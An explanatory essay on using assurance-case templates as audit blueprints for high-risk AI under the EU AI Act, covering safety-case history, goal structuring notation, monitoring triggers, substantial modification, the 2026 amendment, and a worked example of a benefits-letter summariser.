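# Assurance-case templates as audit blueprints under risk-based AI regulation

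## What an assurance-case template is and how an auditor can use it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context of use. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of British nuclear sites must write one, and government inspectors assess it. The offshore oil industry, the railways and military procurement later adopted the method, and people who build or buy artificial intelligence have begun to use it.

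A template sets out the structure of an assurance case's argument in advance and leaves blanks for the particular system. It can also specify what evidence the developer must provide, which observations would require the argument to be reconsidered, and where an outsider can examine it. An auditor could then use the template as a plan for the audit. The idea is appealing under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks.

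### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, the 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a claim as an assertion that its author can show to be true with appropriate confidence. One example is that reactor fuel stays intact as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

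A small invented example shows why the argument deserves separate treatment. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarise the letters that applicants send in, and caseworkers decide requests with the summary in front of them. The office wants to avoid refusing someone because the summary left out a material fact that the caseworker never saw. Its top claim is that this happens in fewer than one refusal in 1,000. Two sub-claims support it:

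- The summariser leaves out a material fact in fewer than 2% of the letters behind refused requests. As evidence, raters compared 1,000 summaries with the original letters and found 11 omissions, which puts the true rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence.
- Caseworkers skip the original letter in fewer than 2% of refusals. As evidence, the office has access logs from a trial with 400 refusals, in which caseworkers failed to open the letter twice. That puts the true rate below about 1.6%, again with 95% confidence.

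The argument relies on multiplying the two rates: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or four refusals in 10,000, which is well inside the limit. This works only if caseworkers skip the letter no more often when the summary is defective than when it is sound, and that may well be false. A summary that omits the awkward fact makes a refusal look easy, and a busy caseworker is more likely to skip the letter when the refusal looks easy. Even if both pieces of evidence are accurate, caseworkers could be skipping the letter every time the summary is defective. Up to 2% of refusals would then be wrong, which is twenty times the limit.

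### The same argument as a diagram

Engineers often draw such arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers, now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A circle holds a reference to an item of evidence, called a "solution". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly describes how the lower claims support the higher one. An oval holds an assumption if it has an A beside it, or a justification if it has a J. Another symbol gives the context in which a claim holds, such as the type of letter or the office. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to its support, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context and assumptions. Loops are not allowed,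 so no claim can end up supporting itself.

The diagram for the benefits office has the one-in-1,000 claim at the top and a parallelogram below it labelled "argument by multiplying two failure rates". Below the parallelogram are two rectangles, each with its circle. An oval attached to the parallelogram contains the assumption about skipped letters. SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported, so the ovals are a good place for an auditor to start. The diagram proves nothing by itself, as SCSC points out, but it makes the reasoning easier to find and challenge.

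### Templates, patterns and checklists

A pattern is a reusable fragment of argument. SCSC wants each pattern to come with a written description of its purpose, when it applies, and what work remains after someone has applied it. SCSC uses "template argument" only for a pattern that has no undeveloped branches and comes with a table of data that fills every blank. Engineers use template arguments to avoid drawing the same argument dozens of times.

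SCSC's slides *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) give a worked example from aviation. The template's top claim is that some software is acceptably safe to operate within some system. A table supplies an engine system, its fuel-control software, and two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. For fuel starvation, it lists three ways the software could contribute, through fuel distribution, the pump or the cut-off valve. The finished diagram follows almost mechanically, with one claim per hazard and one more per contribution. The contribution cells for the braking system hold only "TBD", so nobody could yet complete that argument. The template also assumes that engineers have correctly identified all system hazards, and this assumption appears unchanged in the finished diagram because filling in the blanks does not test it.

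Most people use "template" more loosely, to mean the skeleton of a whole case with blanks to fill. This looser sense is the useful one for an audit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) follows it, offering reusable templates for AI and linking their claims to live measurements. A template for the benefits office would contain the line "[system] leaves out a material fact in fewer than [x]% of [document type]". The finished case names the summariser, sets the limit at 2% and cites the test report.

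An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the benefits office has a test report and an access log, but nothing on the list would prompt the auditor to examine the multiplication. With an assurance case, the auditor can read why each document is supposed to support the claim, and can disagree. In practice, some organisations treat assurance cases much like checklists. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found the car industry split. Some firms used the safety case to store whatever documents the development process produced, while others cared about the argument connecting the documents. A template encourages the first approach because its blanks look like boxes to tick. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod criticised a similar box-ticking approach to safety cases.

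### From Windscale to the railways

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which was revised in 1965. The Act set up a licensing scheme and, as Sujan and colleagues recount, introduced the requirement for a safety case.

Offshore oil came to safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the British continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE),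 Britain's workplace-safety regulator, had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Accidents and privatisation both led Britain to require safety cases for its railways, under regulations made in 1994. A fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987 and a collision at Clapham in 1988 led to public inquiries. The government then broke up and privatised British Rail, so many separate companies had to run trains safely over shared track. Sujan and colleagues thought one strength of the arrangement was that the company in charge of the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases.

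It is hard to say whether any of this made people safer. Of 21 offshore companies in a survey for HSE, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report itself as the main influence. HSE estimated that compliance had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. It also reported a substantial fall in risk, but the figures came from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. They also point out that aircraft are certified without a safety case and have extremely low accident rates.

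The better-documented benefit of safety cases is that operators discover problems while writing them. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, describes a 1970s platform whose operator noticed, while preparing its safety case, long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. The repair cost some £6 million. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore-safety official, concluded that the process of preparing the case matters more than the document. British nuclear regulators seem to agree. The stated aim of ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) is to return safety cases to operators as practical tools, after years in which many people wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulator. Given this record, one can reasonably expect a template for AI audits to expose gaps in a developer's reasoning, but there is little evidence yet that it will reduce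 harm.

### Rules that prescribe measures and rules that set goals

Safety cases belong to a style of law that sets goals rather than prescribing measures. Wilkinson contrasts two British rules about factory machines. Regulations of 1965 prescribed a measure by forbidding anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them securely.

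Prescriptive rules are easy to inspect, but they quickly become outdated where technology changes fast, and a firm can obey them without understanding its own risks. Goal-based rules leave room for new designs and put the burden of proof on the firm, but someone has to judge whether the proof is good enough. In many of the industries that Sujan and colleagues reviewed, the criteria for accepting a safety case were poorly defined, which makes this judgment difficult for a regulator with few staff. The choice between the two approaches comes up again after disasters. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, there were calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British regime, as Paterson describes in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*.

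Under risk-based regulation, duties grow with the risk a system or use poses, and a legislator can write the heavier duties either as measures or as goals. British safety law applies this principle by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money and effort of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR also expects the quality of evidence to match the size of the potential risk and the complexity of the case.

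Wilkinson also points out that a working safety-case regime contains plenty of prescription, but the operator writes it. The operator sets out its own inspections, permits and leak tests, and once the regulator has accepted the case, running the facility in any other way is an offence. A template takes some of this control from the operator, because whoever writes the template decides which claims every operator must defend. The operator still supplies the numbers, the tests and the reasons. If the template also dictates the numbers, little is left of goal-based regulation.

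### Evidence obligations, monitoring triggers and review hooks

An auditor needs a template to contain three kinds of entry besides the argument. An evidence obligation is a duty to produce a named piece of evidence, of a stated quality, by a stated time. A monitoring trigger is a predefined observation or event that requires more monitoring or reopens part of the case. A review hook is a predefined point at which a regulator or independent assessor may or must examine the case.

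Nuclear regulation has close equivalents of all three. Besides matching evidence to risk, ONR expects operators to review each safety case at least every ten years, and sooner if equipment ages faster than expected, standards change or experience elsewhere reveals a problem. It can direct an operator to carry out a review. It may also set hold points, where a project waits until the regulator has enough confidence in the next step.

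*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI at the US Department of Defense. Developers would write an assurance plan before they build the case. The plan would name the types of evidence, the methods for reviewing and accepting the case, and the quantities to monitor in use, such as how far incoming data have drifted from what the developers tested. Reassessment would follow at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

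A few fields can be enough. In the benefits office, the most urgent one concerns the assumption in the oval. The office can replace it with a testable claim that, when a summary is defective, the caseworker fails to notice the missing fact less than 5% of the time. Since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, that is exactly what the top claim needs. The argument then no longer needs the access logs, which a checklist would still require.

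| Function | Fields | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence obligation | Owner | Head of casework |
| | Quality criteria | Caseworkers decide 200 closed requests from summaries with one material fact removed, without knowing of the removal; they miss at most four of the facts |
| | Expiry date | Twelve months after the trial, or the day the supplier changes the model |
| Monitoring trigger | Measure | Omissions in a monthly sample of 300 refused requests |
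| | Limit | Eight or more |
| | Required response | Caseworkers read every letter before refusing, until a new test of 1,000 letters puts the rate below 2% |
| Review hook | Reviewer | An assessor independent of the office and the supplier, before first use and after every trigger |
| | Powers | To see all records and rerun tests on letters of the assessor's choice |
| | Possible decisions | Accept, accept with conditions, or suspend use |

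The limit of eight is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases, and the auditor should ask to see the calculations behind it. If the true omission rate stays at the 1.1% found in the original test, the trigger will fire by chance in about one month in fifty. If the rate jumps to 4%, it will fire in roughly nine months out of ten. But if the rate creeps up to 2%, the threshold in the claim, it will fire in only about one month in four. A second limit on the running total over six months would catch slow drift better.

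The expiry date guards against using test results from one version of software to support a claim about a later version, a weakness that SCSC singles out. The powers in the review hook matter because, according to Wilkinson, operators take more care when they know a competent regulator will challenge the case and can compel a remedy. An assessor who could only write a letter of concern would have much less effect on the benefits office.

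With the entries in place, the audit can follow the order of work in SCSC's guidance. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for structural faults, such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, and then for reasoning that is explained too little to judge. The reviewer then tries to defeat the argument and checks that each item of evidence exists and supports what the author claims for it. If a stage goes badly, there may be little point in going on to the next. SCSC reports that reviewers too often spend their effort on "industrial archaeology", which means searching the documents to find the argument. A common template should remove most of that work. At the benefits office, it would leave the assessor time to compare fifty archived letters with their summaries.

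## What the EU AI Act demands of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to collect most of the evidence that an assurance case would use, to monitor their systems in operation and to give the authorities access to their files. It does not require an argument connecting that evidence to a conclusion, and it does not use the terms "assurance case" or "safety case".

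The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before its rules for high-risk systems applied. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows the amended Act article by article. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Deployers, who use a system professionally, have fewer duties. The supplier of the benefits office's summariser is the provider, and the office is the deployer.

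### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act has four levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are the next level and have heavy duties. Below them, some systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and most have no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

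A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU laws listed in Annex I regulate and require an outside body to assess. Such products include certain medical devices and lifts. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

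Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, records that judgement and registers the system. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, can later overrule the provider.

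The benefits summariser is a good test of this exemption. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. The supplier could argue that summarising a letter is only preparatory, since a caseworker decides. But if caseworkers tend to refuse benefits because of what the summary says, the summary largely determines the decision. An auditor should examine the classification first, because nearly all the requirements below do not apply if the supplier's argument holds.

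### Evidence

The Act's main evidence duties for providers are these:

| Article | What the provider must have |
|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that runs for the system's whole life, including tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand |
| 10 | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; a search for harmful biases and gaps |
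| 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation, ready before marketing and kept up to date |
| 12 | Automatic logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications |
| 13 | Instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is, where its limits lie and how to oversee it |
| 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
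| 17 | A quality management system, with procedures for testing, managing changes and reporting incidents |
| 18 | Records that remain available to authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market |

The Act specifies what evidence providers must produce and usually when it is due, but it mostly defines the required quality with words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Article 9 requires providers to set their thresholds before testing, so they can't choose thresholds to fit the results. They can still set lenient ones, however, and the Act contains no numbers to compare them against.

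Annex IV comes closest to requiring an argument. The provider must record the rationale and assumptions behind its main design choices, any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, and why its performance metrics suit the system. Article 11 requires the documentation to "demonstrate" compliance. But nobody has to connect these pieces of reasoning into a single argument, so a complete file could still contain an unnoticed flaw like the one in the benefits office's multiplication.

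Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified documentation form, which reviewers must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies. An audit template that assumes a full Annex IV file would therefore not fit some of the firms it is meant for.

### Triggers

Once a system is in use, Article 72 requires its provider to follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data to check that the system still meets the requirements. Deployers supply some of this data. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

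Article 20 requires a provider with reason to consider its system non-compliant to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.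 The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause.

These deadlines start only when somebody notices a problem. At the benefits office, the caseworker would not know that the software had failed, and very often neither would the applicant. A monthly sample of letters would reveal the failure, but the Act lets the provider decide whether to include one in the monitoring plan. Most of the triggers in the Act are events or suspicions, and numerical triggers, such as eight omissions in 300 letters, have to come from the plan.

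Breaching most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text.

### Review

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, someone must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Article 43 decides who:

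| System | Who assesses it before marketing |
|---|---|
| Annex III, all areas except biometrics | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law designates, with the AI requirements added to the same assessment |
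| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft | Authorities or bodies under the sector's own law |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. *Article 43*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this role to the market surveillance authority when a system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions.

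The first row covers most of the systems that people worry about in daily life. Software that ranks job applicants, scores exams, rates borrowers or helps to decide on benefits can go on sale without anyone outside the provider having reviewed its technical documentation. Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system complies, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that development and monitoring match the documentation. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas later.

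Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, gets access to the training and test data, and can demand more tests or run its own. If everything else proves insufficient, it can inspect the trained model and its parameters. It then carries out periodic audits.

Authorities have similar powers over systems already on the market, including those their providers assessed themselves. Article 74 gives them full access to documentation and data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other ways of checking. When an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.

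The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter premises, appoint outside auditors and order a company to explain its system. Companies can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding.

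For a self-assessed system, the Act provides for outside review only after launch, and only if the authority decides to carry it out. A scheduled outside review before first use, like the one in the benefits office's template, would go beyond the Act, so the developer or the customer would have to choose it.

### When a change makes a system new

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was on the day. If someone later makes a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. The definition in Article 3(23) works as a sequence of questions:

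1. Is the system high-risk, and already on the market or in service? If it is not high-risk, the only question is whether the change makes it so.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which run from Article 8 to Article 15?
4. Or does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed?

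An unplanned change is substantial if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. Whoever made the change becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties, even if they are a customer with no experience of building AI.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the documentation to describe the technical means by which the provider will keep the changing system compliant.

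CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, tries the test on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | What decides the matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer one, and accuracy changes markedly | Whether the first assessment anticipated such a swap | Substantial if it did not |
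| The retailer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, and results shift slightly between demographic groups | Whether the vendor planned the retraining, and how large a shift it allowed | Not substantial within the plan; uncertain outside it |
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, with performance reviews, attendance data and video analysis added | Whether the assessed purpose included promotion | Substantial; the retailer becomes the provider |
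| The retailer extends the tool to every job it advertises | Whether a wider group of applicants amounts to a new purpose | Unclear |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Whether the new setting affects compliance | Unclear, although no code has changed |

Whether retraining counts as a planned change depends on the vendor's original documentation. Suppose the vendor's plan permits yearly retraining as long as accuracy for each group stays within two percentage points of the assessed figure. Retraining that lowers one group's accuracy by one point is then a planned change. If it lowers that accuracy by three points, it falls outside the plan, and someone has to work out whether it has affected compliance. If the vendor had never mentioned retraining, someone would have to work this out in both cases.

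Vendors therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, and CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. A plan that permits "periodic model updates" without further detail would allow almost any change. An assurance case could make this harder, because the vendor would have to argue that the system stays acceptable anywhere within the plan's limits and produce evidence from near those limits, where problems are most likely.

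The Commission's general guide to product law, on which the AI Act's concept of substantial modification draws, allows a manufacturer to reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for aspects that the change does not affect. It is difficult to work out what a change affects from a pile of documents. In an assurance case, an engineer can trace the links upwards from the replaced model to the claims that relied on it.

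### Systems that keep learning, and agents

The test for substantial modification compares a modified system with an assessed one, and it works best when changes are few and discrete. CERRE finds the boundary between a routine update and a substantial modification unclear even for ordinary software. Under the Act's definition, a change is substantial if compliance "is affected", whereas the European Commission's *Recital 128* covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any retraining may affect compliance, so a cautious provider following the recital's wording would reassess the system after almost every retraining.

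Gradual drift creates the opposite problem. Twelve small updates can each pass the test but together produce a system that nobody would have approved. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such a series adds up to a substantial modification, but warns of the cost. It also wants routine changes generally to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all gain from that exemption, were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper states that the views are the author's own. The periodic check seems worthwhile despite its cost to such companies. A template can include it by adding one line that requires comparison with the originally assessed version as well as the previous one.

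It is also unclear who should reassess what when an update to one system affects others connected to it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score a patient's risk before surgery, and the score influences the anaesthetic advice from a second system and the alarm thresholds of a third. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a pre-declared plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Considered alone, the update is not substantial. But the scores now have a different meaning from those the makers of the other two systems used for validation, so the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm software.

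The idea of an intended purpose is hard to apply to agents, which plan and use tools on their own. A company might give a general-purpose agent access to its internal systems to help with office work, and the agent might start comparing job candidates as part of a larger task. If the company had chosen to build a recruitment tool on the same model, Article 25 would have made it the provider of a high-risk system, but here nobody made that choice. There may also be no earlier conformity assessment to compare the agent's behaviour against. CERRE asks for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the organisation that deployed it is responsible, and the 2026 amendment doesn't settle this. The amendment explicitly mentions agentic AI only once, in a list of codes that show which technologies a notified body is competent to assess, where agents share a code with "other emerging AI technologies".

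Until guidance arrives, deployers could write down the boundary themselves. For example, they could claim that "the agent does not rank or compare job applicants", cite access restrictions and logs as evidence, and treat the first log entry that contradicts the claim as a trigger.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core of the high-risk regime. The classification rules, the system requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a year later.

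The amendment did not postpone the rules on monitoring and incident reporting, which are in a different part of the Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. That date seems to have little practical effect yet, because the amendment postponed the article that makes a system high-risk.

If a provider has lawfully marketed even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and that would include the benefits summariser if it counts as high-risk. A private employer's hiring software has no such deadline, so a vendor could launch it in November 2027 and then have a reason to avoid improving the design.

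The original Act provided for something like a binding template only for the monitoring plan. Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a standard form for the plan, with a list of its contents, by February 2026. The European Union removed that requirement, saying that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. Providers must still include a plan in their technical documentation, but they can choose their own measures and limits, so authorities will find it harder to compare monitoring across providers.

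Harmonised standards are late too. Once the EU's Official Journal cites these European technical standards, providers who follow them gain a presumption of conformity. The amendment's preamble, dated July 2026, still describes their preparation as delayed and gives the delay as a reason for the new dates. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the arrival of standards and guidance, but according to CERRE, Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties may therefore begin before the standards are ready. Providers of biometric systems would be most affected, because they cannot choose to assess themselves without standards or common specifications. Other providers would have to justify in detail how their own solutions meet the law, a task well suited to an assurance case.

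Supporters defended the package as simplification. According to the preamble, late standards and slow national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and more time would avoid expense without lowering protection. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its announcement, *AI Act* (2026), stresses that the main provisions and the risk-based approach remain.

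In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. This is largely right on the substance, since Articles 9 to 15 remain almost intact. The changes can also be criticized from the opposite side, because job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators had already judged necessary, and may wait much longer where a vendor leaves an old design unchanged.

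### How much residual risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its precautions. Under Article 9(5), the provider's measures must reduce this risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act sets no criterion for acceptability, and for most Annex III systems the provider is the first to judge it.

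Lawmakers and scholars have long disagreed about how strict this standard should be. The Commission's first draft wanted providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable if read narrowly, since a provider can nearly always reduce risk a little further. They preferred Parliament's version, which introduced reasonableness and so let providers weigh costs against benefits. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in which risks count as acceptable.

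The final text is a compromise, and both camps can find support in it. Providers must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", with no mention of cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate through design or through information to users, and it refers to an appropriate balance between measures. Suppose that adding a second language model to check the first would halve the summariser's omissions but triple its running costs. This is technically feasible, so under a strict reading the provider would have to do it. Under the British test of reasonable practicability, the provider might be able to decline because of the cost.

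The cost-sensitive reading is more workable, but it requires detailed records. Without them, a risk could be "judged to be acceptable" merely because the provider was satisfied with it. A provider that rejects a feasible safeguard should therefore have to document what the safeguard would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented and who considered that harm tolerable.

### Putting the first steps of the argument into law

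ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, proposed a way for legislators to supply some of the missing argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) starts from the safety of industrial machinery, where engineers rate the risk of a malfunction to get a "safety integrity level" and then use a table to look up the precautions that level requires.

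This scheme suits machine learning badly. Its tables cover conventional programming, and nobody has shown which precautions would be equally effective for a trained model. The highest level also allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put typical error rates for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000. They concluded that developers should argue, case by case, that their chosen precautions are sufficient.

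A law that merely demanded "an assurance case" would be too vague, so they suggested that regulation fix the first reasoning steps and turn the resulting claims into the legal requirements. Applied to Article 9, this might look as follows. The top claim is that the system's residual risk is acceptable for its intended purpose. The law would state that this holds if three further claims hold:

- The provider has identified the known and reasonably foreseeable risks.
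- It has reduced each of them as far as reasonably practicable.
- The risk that remains is below a stated target.

Each provider would then build its own argument underneath. The second and third claims follow the structure that Adler and Klaes propose for trained models. Including both deals with part of the dispute over residual risk, though someone would still have to set the target. A provider could not stop at the target if a cheap improvement were available, or excuse a dangerous system because improving it was expensive.

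The present Act already contains many of the claims, but it assumes, without stating the reasoning, that a system which satisfies Articles 8 to 15 is safe enough to sell. This can be wrong, and Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If the law stated the reasoning, reviewers could look for the assumption that had failed.

Adler and Klaes also report problems that came up in discussions with industry, insurers and standards bodies. Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, and current methods for calculating confidence in an argument are too weak to rely on. Suppliers hesitate to reveal trade secrets, few people know both safety engineering and data science, and checklists can be quicker and cheaper than assurance cases. The project recommended trials in regulatory test environments, support for standards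 and a change of culture among engineers. This is sensible, because a workshop can show that experts find an idea plausible but not that auditors can use it.

The draft Act of that time did not consider assurance cases, and neither does the final Act. Machinery, where ExamAI began, may offer another opportunity to use them. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and instructed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission could write some of these requirements as linked claims.

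### What a mapping leaves out

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the law into a catalogue of checks. It sorts the law's duties into eleven groups. Seven come from the Commission's earlier ethics guidelines, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. The paper then divides each group into smaller requirements and attaches verification methods drawn from standards, audit manuals and research.

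The catalogue labels each method as either a control (a procedure or safeguard that an assessor confirms is there) or a test of how the system behaves. A second label shows whether the method concerns data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product. Under robustness, for example, the catalogue includes stress testing, monitoring for data drift and a check that the model's confidence scores match its real performance.

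The catalogue is useful because it gives assessors a list of specific tasks for checking the "appropriate level of robustness" in Article 15, and lets assessors in different countries compare their results. Buscemi and colleagues present it as a reusable reference that others can adapt, and do not claim that it is complete.

The table's entries on human oversight show its limits. All seven methods are controls. An assessor confirms that a person can override the system, that operators can supervise it and that tamper-evident logs exist. The benefits office could pass every relevant check while its caseworkers miss most of the omissions, because no entry requires a test of how often people catch an error. Some other entries, such as letting users opt out of AI functions, go beyond what Article 14 requires, and the table cites a reference for them without explaining why they bear on oversight.

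Writing an argument would expose both problems. The claim that caseworkers notice a missing fact at least 95% of the time needs a test, and an override button is not evidence for it. An argument also needs a threshold for each result and a rule for combining results, which a catalogue cannot set row by row. The catalogue can still suggest evidence for a template's lower branches, while the claim above each branch determines how much drift, or how many missed facts, the office can tolerate.

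## The CSIRO template and a tender-evaluation system

In January 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published a template intended to connect evidence to a conclusion about safety, something a catalogue of checks cannot do. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into types, combines the types into four reusable patterns, and applies one pattern to software that helps a government choose suppliers. (The paper has also appeared as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.) The types and patterns are quite useful to an auditor. The worked example is weaker, because it fills in every part of the template but still claims more than its evidence supports.

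### The review behind the template

The template rests on a literature review in which Lee and colleagues searched four digital libraries, followed citations from nine chosen papers and ended up with 112 studies. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to operational monitoring. The studies often omitted what result would count as acceptable, or how good the evidence had to be. These omissions are serious for an auditor because a case with no acceptance criterion can't fail.

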